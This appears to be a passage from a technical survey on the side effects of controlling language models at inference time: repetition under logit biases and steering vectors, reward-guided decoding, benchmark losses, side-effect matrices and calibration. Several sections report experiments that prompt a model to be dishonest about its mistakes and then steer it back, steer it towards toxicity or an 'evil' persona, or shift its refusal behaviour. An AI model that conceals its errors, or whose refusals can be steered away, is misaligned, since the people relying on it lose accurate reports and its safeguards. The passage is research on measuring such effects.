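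The repeated n-gram rate measures repetition instead. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) calls it Rep-n and defines it as the fraction of n-grams that recur, which could mean two things. The soup sentence has nine three-word runs, four of them different. Counting only the extra copies gives 5/9, or 56%, while counting every run that occurs more than once gives 100%. Rep-n values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers count the same way.

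The ARGS paper (Khanov et al.) multiplies distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4 to get one diversity score. The soup sentence scores 0.40 × 0.44 × 0.50, or about 0.09.

All these ratios tend to fall as a text gets longer. If the soup loop ran for 100 words, its type-token ratio would be 0.04. The ratio also falls in good prose, because words such as "the" have to be repeated. A 50-word answer might contain 40 different words (0.80) and a 500-word answer 230 (0.46), although the longer one reads just as well. Distinct-2 usually falls more slowly, since pairs recur less often than single words.

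Shorter texts have an advantage on all of these ratios, so length matters whenever a control changes it. In one example from Eshraghi and colleagues, a model steered towards sadness stopped after three sentences, while the unsteered model wrote until it hit the token limit. Scoring the same number of words from each answer removes the advantage but misses loops that start after that point.

Measuring variety across answers requires several answers to the same prompt. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The average embedding similarity is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers (190 pairs for twenty answers). A mean close to 1 indicates that the answers have nearly the same meaning.

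MAUVE compares two collections of texts. It embeds every text, clusters the embeddings and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. This gives each collection a distribution over the clusters. MAUVE then computes KL divergences between each distribution and mixtures of the two, and combines them into a score that is near 1 when the collections match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If a controlled model has stopped writing some kinds of answer, MAUVE can detect the gap, provided the clusters separate those kinds from the others.

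Both measures also change when the control has its intended effect. A control that makes every answer mention soup makes the answers more alike, as the user wanted. It is fairer to compare these answers with answers from the unsteered model that happen to mention soup.

### How a steady push turns into a loop

A fixed token bias can make text repetitive because it still applies after the text has met its goal. Suppose the goal is to mention soup once, the word "soup" has a 1% chance at each position, and the control adds 4 to its logit. This multiplies the word's odds by $e^4$, about 55, and raises its chance to 36%. The control still adds 4 to the logit at each position after the first mention.

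Using a word once can also make the model more likely to use it again. Suppose one mention of "soup" raises the chance of another from 1% to 3% in the unsteered model, where the word remains rare. With the bias, the same mention raises the chance from 36% to 63%, and each further mention can raise it again.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes it hard for text to leave a repetitive loop because no random draw can interrupt it. A low temperature has nearly the same effect. At a temperature of 0.1, a token that was 1.2 times as likely as the next most likely token becomes 6.2 times as likely.

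A fixed word table keeps boosting the same words throughout the text, but the classifier in FUDGE partly avoids this source of repetition. Once the answer has mentioned soup, the classifier predicts with near certainty that the finished text will meet the goal, whichever token comes next. All candidates then get about the same factor, which the softmax cancels.

A weak bias can make text more varied. In the earlier example "The talks will", the unsteered probabilities of the four candidate words have the same entropy as a choice among 3.3 equally likely words. The bias of 1.5 on the two simple words evens out the probabilities and raises that number to 4.0, while a bias of 6 lowers it to 2.1. Diversity can therefore rise before it falls, so a measurement at one strength can't show whether a stronger bias would raise or lower it.

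Steering with a constant vector is just as persistent, and at extreme strength it leads to loops more directly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that the logits then depend on the vector and no longer on the prompt. Every position therefore has almost the same next-token distribution, so greedy decoding would repeat one token forever and sampling would keep drawing from the same few. At lower strengths, the vector can still push the hidden state outside its usual range at every step, and each later position attends to keys and values that earlier steering has already changed.

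### Amplifying the difference between two distributions

PREADD can also boost implausible tokens too much. Its multiplier is the ratio of a token's probabilities with and without the prefix, raised to the power $\alpha$, and this can be huge even for a token that is unlikely in both cases. For example, a prefix might raise a sensible word from 20% to 30% and a nonsensical fragment from one in a million to one in ten thousand. At $\alpha = 2$, the sensible word's weight before renormalising is 0.45 and the fragment's is 0.01. At $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.68 and 1, so the fragment becomes more likely than the sensible word.

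Pei and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt change when they used the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. In the table, success is the share of continuations that a classifier rated negative, perplexity is measured with GPT-3, and relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Success | Perplexity | Relevance |
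|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 17% | 51 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 41% | 56 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 63% | 68 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 73 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 47% | 88 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 41% | 130 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 48% | 194 | 0.21 |

Pei and colleagues report degenerate text at a control strength of about 2.5, and beyond that the control also works less well. They attribute this to nonsensical tokens but did not measure repetition, so "degenerate" could cover loops as well as gibberish. Loops usually have low perplexity, though, so perplexity values near 200 suggest that gibberish was the main problem.

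They found the failure mostly when they pushed towards a prefix. When they pushed away from a toxic prefix, average toxicity kept falling, from 0.27 at a strength of −2 to 0.21 at −5, while perplexity rose from 83 to 198. The drop in toxicity is weak evidence of better control, because a classifier may well rate gibberish as harmless.

Pei and colleagues' gender-bias test measures how far the probability of a female pronoun is from 50%, averaged over 40 occupations. The gap was smallest, at 0.149, for a strength of −1.5, and grew to 0.164 at −5. They suspect corrupted logits here too, but pushing some probabilities past 50% would produce the same pattern even if the text were undamaged. At a strength of −1, the probability for "salesperson" had already moved from 48% to 68%.

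Classifier-free guidance strengthens a prompt by amplifying the difference the prompt makes to the logits. In principle, it has the same weakness, as would contrastive decoding without its cut-off.

### Diversity under reward guidance

ARGS uses a reward model to steer decoding. In 2024 Khanov and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on helpful and harmless dialogue. With greedy decoding, adding the reward generally increased diversity. Coherence, measured as the embedding similarity between a prompt and its continuation, held up at reward weights of 0.5 and 1 but fell when the weight was too large. As the weight increased, the average reward rose and then declined.

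The rise in diversity reflects the baseline as much as ARGS. The baseline, greedy decoding without a reward, is prone to loops. In one of the paper's examples, it repeated a question about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect, while ARGS produced a plan for the light show. A reward that disrupts such a loop raises the diversity score, but the comparison doesn't show that ARGS produces more varied text than ordinary sampling. The coherence measure can also miss repetition, because a loop made of the prompt's own words would score well on it.

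Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, applied the same measures to newer models. They used two sets of prompts to test ARGS on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, on Qwen. On Llama, controlled decoding did not improve the reward. Across the four combinations of model and prompt set, ARGS changed diversity by between −0.02 and +0.03. On Qwen, controlled decoding lowered diversity by 0.01 with one prompt set and 0.02 with the other.

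They also passed the reward through an S-shaped curve before using it, so that responses well above a threshold for that prompt get close to a fixed maximum and those well below it get almost nothing. The table shows the results for Qwen on questions from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

| Method | Reward used for guidance | Diversity | Coherence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no control | none | 0.79 | 0.64 | 2.95 |
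| ARGS | original | 0.82 | 0.66 | 3.26 |
| ARGS | curve centred on the mean of sampled rewards | 0.74 | 0.63 | 3.30 |
| ARGS | curve centred on the computed threshold | 0.81 | 0.66 | 3.40 |
| controlled decoding | original | 0.77 | 0.65 | 3.10 |
| controlled decoding | rescaled by sampled minimum and maximum | 0.69 | 0.61 | 3.09 |
| controlled decoding | curve centred on the computed threshold | 0.78 | 0.65 | 3.37 |

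Rescaling the reward for controlled decoding lowered diversity by 0.08 without increasing the reward, so a stronger target effect does not explain the loss. With the computed threshold, both methods reached a higher reward, and their outputs were about as diverse as the uncontrolled model's.

An average diversity score doesn't show how the damage is spread across answers. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 might mean that every answer became slightly more repetitive, or that about one in seven collapsed into a loop with a score of 0.05 while the rest were unaffected. The second case is much worse for a user. Reporting the share of collapsed answers, as Pletenev does, distinguishes the two cases.

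These results describe moderate control. Wang and colleagues chose the reward strength that worked best before the output began to deteriorate, then used it for every variant. In a separate test with Qwen, they raised the strength of ARGS further. The average reward went up, but GPT-4 rated the controlled answer as good as or better than the uncontrolled one less than 40% of the time. Limiting the reward per token to 2 prevented this. The test measured only reward and GPT-4's ratings, so it does not show whether the answers became repetitive. The main experiments used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt, so their diversity scores do not measure how similar several answers to the same prompt would be.

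### Repetition under steering

For steering, the broadest evidence here comes from Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They had 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers. To control topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, they built each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and added it with multipliers from −5 to 5. Quality dropped substantially at multipliers above 2 or below −2. At moderate strengths, word-level distinct-2 was the most sensitive of their quality measures.

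The summaries first included invented facts that suited the goal, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher steering strengths, they became strings of words associated with the steering direction, as expected from the limiting argument about strong steering. A repetition score would not detect the invented facts, because they need not repeat anything.

Text quality collapsed soonest under toxicity steering. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, quality fell sharply at multipliers above 1. Little toxic text appeared below 2, and by then the summaries were often just the same toxic words repeated. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which counteracts the steering until it is strong enough to break the model. The length of the vector could also contribute. They multiply the raw difference of means, so if the toxicity vector is longer than the sentiment vector,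 the same multiplier changes the hidden state more.

Larger models withstood strong steering better. Adding a prompt that asked for the property being steered reduced the steering strength needed. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, a steering multiplier of 0.5 with such a prompt shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without one. Even with the prompt, large multipliers damaged the text.

If loops arise partly because steering continues after the text has met its goal, stopping it at that point should help. Braun and colleagues tested this by projecting the current hidden state onto the line through the means of the two sets of example texts. They didn't steer a token when its state was already further along that line than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control. Lowering the multiplier would also do both, so the test doesn't show that the timing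 caused the reduction in damage.

Eshraghi and colleagues instead skipped tokens at random. They built their vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. For each vector, they chose the ten directions whose activity differed most between two sets of texts, such as fearful and neutral ones, and combined them into a vector of length 1. They added it at each position with probability $p$.

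In the toxicity experiment on Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition (Rep-3 and Rep-4) rose with the share of steered tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering them all. Inducing emotions required steering more tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the toxicity reduction only from 0.24 to 0.26, but increased the gain in the probability of fear from 0.11 to 0.25.

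Steering half of the tokens therefore does less collateral damage and reduces toxicity almost as much. It is less clear whether this works better than a gentler push at every token. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the size of the push fixed while they varied $p$, and they describe the two settings as interchangeable ways to reach the same shift. When they steered every token, the effect levelled off as they increased the push, so a smaller push might also have kept most of the toxicity reduction.

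### Remedies and what they change

A plausibility limit, such as the one in DExperts, has to be applied before the control, as Pei and colleagues recommend for PREADD. In the example above, the nonsensical fragment has the highest probability at a strength of 3, so a top-$k$ cut-off applied afterwards would keep it. A limit does little to prevent loops, because the next word of a loop is highly plausible once the context contains several copies.

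For steering, Eshraghi and colleagues use three other remedies, two of which change the hidden state. Norm restoration scales the steered state back to its original length:

$$h' \leftarrow h'\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h'\rVert}$$

Without norm restoration, a steered state could be so long that what the later layers add to it would have little effect. Norm restoration corrects the length but not the change in direction. If the steering vector is ten times as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, rescaling the sum to the original length shrinks the hidden state's contribution to about 10% of its original size.

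Clamping keeps the state's projection onto the steering direction, $h'\cdot v$, within a chosen range, here 0 to 40, by moving any value outside the range to the nearest end. A state that already has plenty of the target feature then gets a smaller push, much as in the conditional steering that Braun and colleagues tested. The upper limit could easily take effect on Gemma, where the push was 30 to 35, but it probably seldom did on Llama, where the push was 2 to 2.5.

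The third remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The sampler usually divides a positive logit by the penalty. With the study's value of 1.1, a logit of 20 becomes 18.2, which divides the token's odds by about 6, while a logit of 5 becomes 4.5, which divides them by about 1.6. Adding 15 to every logit would leave the original probabilities unchanged but make the penalty much harsher, so the same setting can act differently on different models. The study's temperature of 0.1 magnifies the drop from 20 to 18.2 tenfold, from 1.8 to 18, so the repeated token becomes much less likely than almost any new token whose logit was originally within 1.8 of its own.

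The repetition penalty applies to "the" and to a person's name as much as to a word in a loop, so it can push a model to replace a name it should repeat. It can also improve distinct-n simply by forcing the model to use synonyms.

With all three remedies on, perplexity in part of the Gemma toxicity experiment fell from about 82 to 30, and Rep-3 and Rep-4 fell to roughly a third of their values without the remedies. Eshraghi and colleagues switched the three on and off only as a group, so the penalty alone might account for most of the drop in repetition. They conclude that the remedies do not weaken the steering, since the same push is applied with and without them. But norm restoration and clamping both alter that push after it is applied, and Eshraghi and colleagues report perplexity and repetition for this comparison but not toxicity scores.

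A repetition penalty is a form of logit reweighting because it adjusts token scores after the final layer, based on the text so far. A steering experiment that uses one therefore measures the combined effect of both methods, and low repetition shouldn't be credited to steering. The baseline needs the same penalty. Eshraghi and colleagues describe their baseline as unmodified generation but also list the penalty among their general generation settings, so it is unclear whether the baseline had it. If it didn't, steered text could score as less repetitive than unsteered text even if steering made repetition worse.

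Running the model with and without steering, each with and without the repetition penalty, would separate the effect of steering from that of the penalty. The two runs without the penalty show what steering alone does to repetition. The two runs with it show what a user of the combined system would get. If the effect of steering differs between the pairs, the penalty is hiding or adding to some of the damage.

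## What do capability benchmarks and tests of other behaviours detect?

Controlled text can be fluent and varied and still contain wrong answers. To detect this, researchers run capability benchmarks with the control on and off and compare the scores. Some also test behaviours that the control was not meant to affect, such as refusing harmful requests. A benchmark can only detect damage that affects the tokens it scores, so the same method can look harmless on one test and do badly on another.

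### Two ways to score an answer

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. In the common version of the test, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the test program reads the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. It counts the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't write anything.

A fixed word table usually gives all four MMLU answer letters the same score. Their order then can't change, so accuracy stays exactly the same at any control strength.

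| Next token | No control | Bias of 6 on "The" | Bias of 1.5 on "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 3% | 44% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| C | 60% | 12% | 39% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| The | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| all others | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| Answer that MMLU records | C | C | A |

With the bias on "The", the model would rarely answer with a letter, but the test still records C. The much weaker bias on "A" makes the answer wrong. Because "A" is also an English article, a table of simple words might well include it, and MMLU accuracy would then fall even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

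GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. A word table can do harm at any step of the solution. Suppose Ana has 4 apples and Ben has three times as many. After writing "Ben has 3", the model gives "times" a probability of 70% and "more" 10%. If a control for simple language adds 2 to the logit of "more", "more" becomes slightly more likely than "times". With greedy decoding, the model then writes "3 more" and calculates that Ben has 7 apples instead of 12.

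Small risks add up over a long solution. If a control causes a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, about 18% of 100-token solutions fail. An MMLU question exposes the model to that risk only once.

A lower GSM8K score doesn't always mean worse reasoning, because the scoring program also marks a response wrong if it can't find the answer in it. Reporting how often this happens would separate these cases from wrong answers. An unchanged score can also hide damage, since reweighting or steering may correct some answers and spoil as many others. Counting the questions that changed in each direction would reveal this.

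### The position of the steering

For hidden-state steering, a benchmark result also depends on which tokens the researchers steer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to answer from a supplied passage rather than from memory. Each test passage gave a false answer in place of the true one, and steering counted as successful if the model switched to that false answer.

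Zhang and colleagues compared two methods based on sparse autoencoders. SPARE, an existing method, changes many of the autoencoder's directions at once. Their own method, KPI, changes only 8 to 15, chosen because many other relevant directions activate them. Both methods normally steer only the last token of the prompt, but they also ran MMLU with steering at every token. These are the results for the settings they developed on NQ-Swap, one of their two datasets.

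| Test | Steered tokens | Model | Unsteered | SPARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | last prompt token | Llama-3-8B | 64.1% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| MMLU | last prompt token | Gemma-2-9B | 69.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | all | Llama-3-8B | 64.1% | 24.2% | 63.4% |
| MMLU | all | Gemma-2-9B | 69.6% | 23.0% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K | last prompt token | Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| GSM8K | last prompt token | Gemma-2-9B | 62.6% | 55.4% | 61.6% |

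Applying SPARE at all tokens reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Applying it only at the last prompt token lowered accuracy by less than one point, even though the model computes the probabilities of the four letters at that position. Steering all tokens also changes how the model processes the question, while steering only the last token leaves the stored keys and values for the rest of the question intact.

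SPARE's score on Gemma with all tokens steered was 22.95% with both the NQ-Swap settings and those from the other dataset. Two different interventions are unlikely to produce exactly the same score by chance, so the model may have chosen the same letter every time. Zhang and colleagues report that the collapsed models wrote fragments of web addresses, which a test that only compares four letters can't detect.

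The GSM8K results show that steering a single token can also do harm. The standard error on GSM8K was about 1.3 points, so KPI's loss of one point on Gemma could be chance, but its loss of five points on Llama probably isn't. Steering may have changed the first word of the solution, or later tokens may have attended to the steered token's altered keys and values. Rerunning the same solutions without steering, as in the experiment described earlier, would distinguish between these explanations.

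A test closer to the target behaviour detected damage that MMLU missed. Zhang and colleagues asked the models questions about passages that agreed with the knowledge stored in the models. Unsteered Gemma answered all of these questions correctly. With SPARE applied at the last prompt token, it answered 76.8% correctly, although the same intervention lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. With KPI, it answered 99.2% correctly.

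The comparison between the two methods is less reliable than it looks from these numbers. For some settings, Zhang and colleagues chose a KPI strength below the most effective one because the stronger version did worse on side-effect checks. They don't report doing the same for SPARE.

Many steering methods act only on the response. If steering starts after the last prompt token, it can't change the probabilities of MMLU's four answer letters, so the score matches the unsteered model's at any steering strength. A paper that reports MMLU scores under steering therefore needs to state which positions were steered during the test and whether the same positions are steered in normal use.

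### How much capability does steering cost?

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model a system prompt that told it to be dishonest about its mistakes or dismissive towards people in distress, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A separate model rated the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

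They compared constant steering with two methods that act only on some tokens. Both measure how far the hidden state lies along the steering direction, $\rho$, and leave a token alone if $\rho$ is above a boundary $m$. A classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour sets the boundary. Below it, steer-to-target moves the state to a fixed value $s$, while steer-to-mirror adds an amount proportional to the shortfall:

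$$\text{steer-to-target adds } s-\rho \qquad\qquad \text{steer-to-mirror adds } 2\alpha(m-\rho)$$

Steer-to-mirror moves tokens that fall just short of the boundary much less than steer-to-target does. With a boundary of 0, a target of 10 and a strength $\alpha$ of 4, a token at −0.1 moves by 0.8 under steer-to-mirror and by 10.1 under steer-to-target.

Herbster and colleagues steered all tokens, including those in the prompt. On Llama, many ordinary tokens in benchmark prompts lay below or around the honesty boundary. Steer-to-target treated those below it as dishonest and pushed them all the way to its target. They attribute the method's large loss on MMLU to this. The unsteered model scored 82.2%.

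| Steering towards | Method | Trait score | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| honesty | constant | 75 | about 13 |
| honesty | steer-to-target | 77 | 16 |
| honesty | steer-to-mirror | 62 | 3 |
| compassion | constant | 78 | about 7 |
| compassion | steer-to-target | 75 | 4 |
| compassion | steer-to-mirror | 71 | 0 |

Steer-to-mirror did the least damage, but it also had the smallest effect on the target traits. For both traits, the methods rank in the same order by trait score and by points lost, so part of the difference in damage may reflect how strongly each method was applied.

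Results on MASK, an outside honesty test that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Steer-to-mirror raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 75.5%, and constant steering raised it to 77.1%. Despite these similar gains, constant steering lost about ten more points on MMLU.

Herbster and colleagues also tried steering only the response. Under constant steering, this lowered the honesty score from 75 to 38, close to the 24 that the unsteered model scored with the dishonest prompt, and raised coherence slightly from 89 to 91. Much of the benefit of steering all tokens must therefore come from changing how the model processes the dishonest instructions. Response-only steering would also leave an MMLU score based on letter probabilities unchanged, so a paper that reported honesty under all-token steering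 and MMLU under response-only steering would make the method look far better than it is.

### When knowledge and coherence come apart

Izawa and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their persona experiments. As they increased the steering strength, coherence dropped sharply while MMLU scores hardly changed. For five of the six personas, the drop in MMLU score stayed within 0.5% even at strengths where the text no longer made sense, and only the persona that makes things up had a larger drop.

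They also ran IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, so an incoherent response can still pass. Scores declined modestly, and only at strengths beyond those where coherency had started to collapse.

MMLU was the most sensitive of the three capability benchmarks that Herbster and colleagues used, yet MMLU scores barely changed in Izawa and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that Herbster and colleagues steered the question as well as the answer, whereas Izawa and colleagues steered only the response. When only the response is steered, a one-letter answer has little or no steered text before it, while in an open-ended response the effects of steering can build up over hundreds of tokens. The two studies also used different models, traits and vectors, so this explanation needs a direct test.

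The two papers together show that neither coherence nor MMLU can replace the other as a measure of damage. MMLU alone would have missed the collapse in the persona experiments. With steer-to-target, MMLU fell by 16 points, but coherence was 87, compared with 94 under the dishonest prompt without steering, so measuring only coherence would have missed most of the damage.

The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. Izawa and colleagues identified the three attention heads in each model that contributed most to the personas, and steered only those. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average humour score attainable while keeping coherency at 80 or above was 60.7 for steering the three heads and 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the feed-forward network. However, when they amplified personas such as "evil", steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less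 than steering the heads did.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report the largest drop in coherence. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in a prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 when they prompted two different models.

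The 49.3 is hard to interpret as a measure of the damage done by steering. It averages all trials, and Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, with coherence approaching zero at the top of that range. They don't say which strengths went into the average. If it includes the highest ones, the average reflects settings that nobody would use. The baseline is also a prompted model rather than the same model with neither steering nor prompting.

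Bas and Novak's results by type of behaviour are more informative. Steering expressed personality traits about as strongly as prompting did (90.8 for steering, 87.9 for prompting), but it scored only 51.4 for public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. They conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge such as the details of Curie's life. They steered only layer 15, so a different layer might have worked better for public figures. A poor imitation of Curie is a weak target effect and doesn't show that the model lost knowledge. Testing for lost knowledge would require asking the model factual questions about her while steering it.

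### Capability under logit reweighting

Zhang and colleagues included one logit method, context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the supplied passage and amplifies the difference:

$$z' = z_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

The method made the models follow the false passages in 8% to 17% of cases, compared with 51% to 79% for KPI. Zhang and colleagues tested only its target effect, so their results don't establish whether it also did less damage. MMLU wouldn't help, because its questions come without a passage, so the method's two runs would be identical and it would change nothing. Passages that agree with the model's memory would be a much better test.

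Some older studies tested logit methods on capability benchmarks. Contrastive decoding, for example, compares a strong model with a weak one. O'Brien and Lewis (2023) found in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* that it improved results on GSM8K but slightly worsened factual recall.

Subtracting a weak model's logits from a strong model's can reduce reasoning mistakes but introduce factual ones. If the weak model makes a reasoning mistake more often than the strong one, the subtraction makes that mistake less likely. But both models may be equally likely to answer an easy factual question correctly. Suppose each gives "Paris" a probability of 60%, while "Lyon" has 10% under the strong model and 1% under the weak one. At a strength of 1, the weight of "Paris" stays at 0.6 and that of "Lyon" rises from 0.1 to 1.0, making the wrong city the more likely answer.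 A cut-off at a tenth of the strong model's top probability wouldn't prevent this, because the cut-off would be 6% and "Lyon" has 10%.

Watermarking adds a bias to a pseudo-random set of tokens so that software can later recognise the text. Unlike an ordinary word table, it can easily give the four answer letters in MMLU different biases. If the previous token determines the set, the watermark favours the same letters on every question that ends in "Answer:". A bias of 2 multiplies the odds of a favoured letter against an unfavoured one by 7.4. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) reported average losses of 10% to 20% on classification tasks, about 7% on multiple-choice questions and 10% to 15% on short written answers.

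Forcing a model to write in a fixed format can harm reasoning without favouring any wrong answer. If the format puts an "answer" field before a "reasoning" field, the model has to answer before working through the problem. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found this ordering in GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON responses on one task. In its experiments, stricter formats generally caused larger losses in reasoning. Prompt instructions imposed some of those formats, so not all of the loss is evidence about logit reweighting.

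Proxy-tuning applies DExperts to a broader purpose, using a small chat model as the expert, its untuned version as the anti-expert and a large untuned model as the base. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models to guide the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their guidance closed 88% of the gap between the large model and its own chat version across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Proxy-tuning is meant to raise these scores, so the remaining 12% is a shortfall in the intended effect, not collateral damage.

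These four studies used older models and different tasks, so their losses can't be compared with those from steering. The steering results are more recent and cover side effects in more detail. Logit methods have been tested less, but that doesn't mean they do less damage.

### Changes in other behaviours

A model may keep its knowledge and coherence but become curt, overconfident or too willing to help with dangerous requests. Ong and colleagues looked for such changes across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour that responded reliably, 47 to 52 per model, and measured the effect on all the others.

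For each steered behaviour, they first found the range of strengths that didn't produce degenerate text. They then generated responses to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, with four samples at each. The prompts ranged from coding problems to angry complaints and borderline harmful requests, because a behaviour such as refusal can only change on prompts where it could occur. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on every behaviour from 1 to 4.

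The size of the side effect was calculated by fitting a straight line to the ratings as the strength increased, then multiplying its slope by the width of the range of strengths. For example, a slope of 0.05 over a range of 8 is a change of 0.4 points. Each model required about 128,000 responses.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the hidden state doesn't by itself explain the effects.

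Many of these side effects are versions of the same change, so counting each affected behaviour as a separate kind of damage would exaggerate how many different things had gone wrong. One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. The model either elaborates more, explaining in greater depth and taking more initiative, or becomes terse. Response length alone explains at most 19% of the measured effects.

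Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering vectors predicts side effects poorly, though researchers often use it for this purpose. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%.

Part of the problem is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A prediction based on similarity gives both effects the same sign, so it gets one wrong. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict the effect on refusal, so low similarity is no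 evidence that a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how the push changes on its way through the model. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a linear map $W$ from the steered layer to a later one, and a direction $r_j$ in the later layer that indicates behaviour $j$. Their forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j\rangle.$$

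The formula can predict opposite signs when the two behaviours are swapped. For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. Averaging the effect on a behaviour under all the other steering vectors identified the largest side effects more accurately than the formula did.

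All of these results depend on a model's ratings. A second model agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93 on the responses both rated). Human raters, who didn't know which responses came from which setting, reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of 15 selected behaviours. The matrix is therefore stronger evidence that steering changes many aspects of the text than that people would notice any particular change.

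Another benchmark, *SteeringSafety* (2025), covers 17 safety datasets. According to Herbster and colleagues, it found that changes in the target behaviour often came with unintended changes in others, but it did not measure whether the steered text was coherent. Without that measurement, a garbled reply to a harmful request could be mistaken for a refusal.

None of the logit-reweighting studies described so far measured a comparable matrix of side effects. They could have used Ong and colleagues' method unchanged, since the ratings require only the text and a range of control strengths. The forecast starts from a steering vector, so it would not apply to logit reweighting.

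A researcher could first check a fixed word table by collecting pairs of answers that differ in one behaviour, such as a polite refusal and a rude one, and calculating how much the table changes the log-probability of each. If a table for simple language consistently raises the log-probability of the rude answer relative to the polite one, it probably makes the model ruder. This check takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate new text, but it would miss side effects that build up as the model continues from its own output.

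## Does control distort the model's confidence?

MMLU gives a right answer the same credit whether the model assigned it 51% or 99%, so a control can change the model's confidence without changing its score. This matters when people use that confidence to decide which answers to check. For example, a hospital that reviews only answers below 90% confidence will miss errors if a control raises the model's confidence in wrong answers above that threshold.

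A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that neural networks are usually overconfident, so most models are miscalibrated before any control is applied. Collateral damage is therefore the change in miscalibration when the control is applied.

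### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. The value depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

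A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that is right on 20% of questions and assigns 20% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score accounts for this by averaging $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model above scores 0.16, while one with confidence 1 in every right answer and 0 in every wrong one scores 0. Some papers sum the squared errors over all the answer options, which doubles the score on questions with two options.

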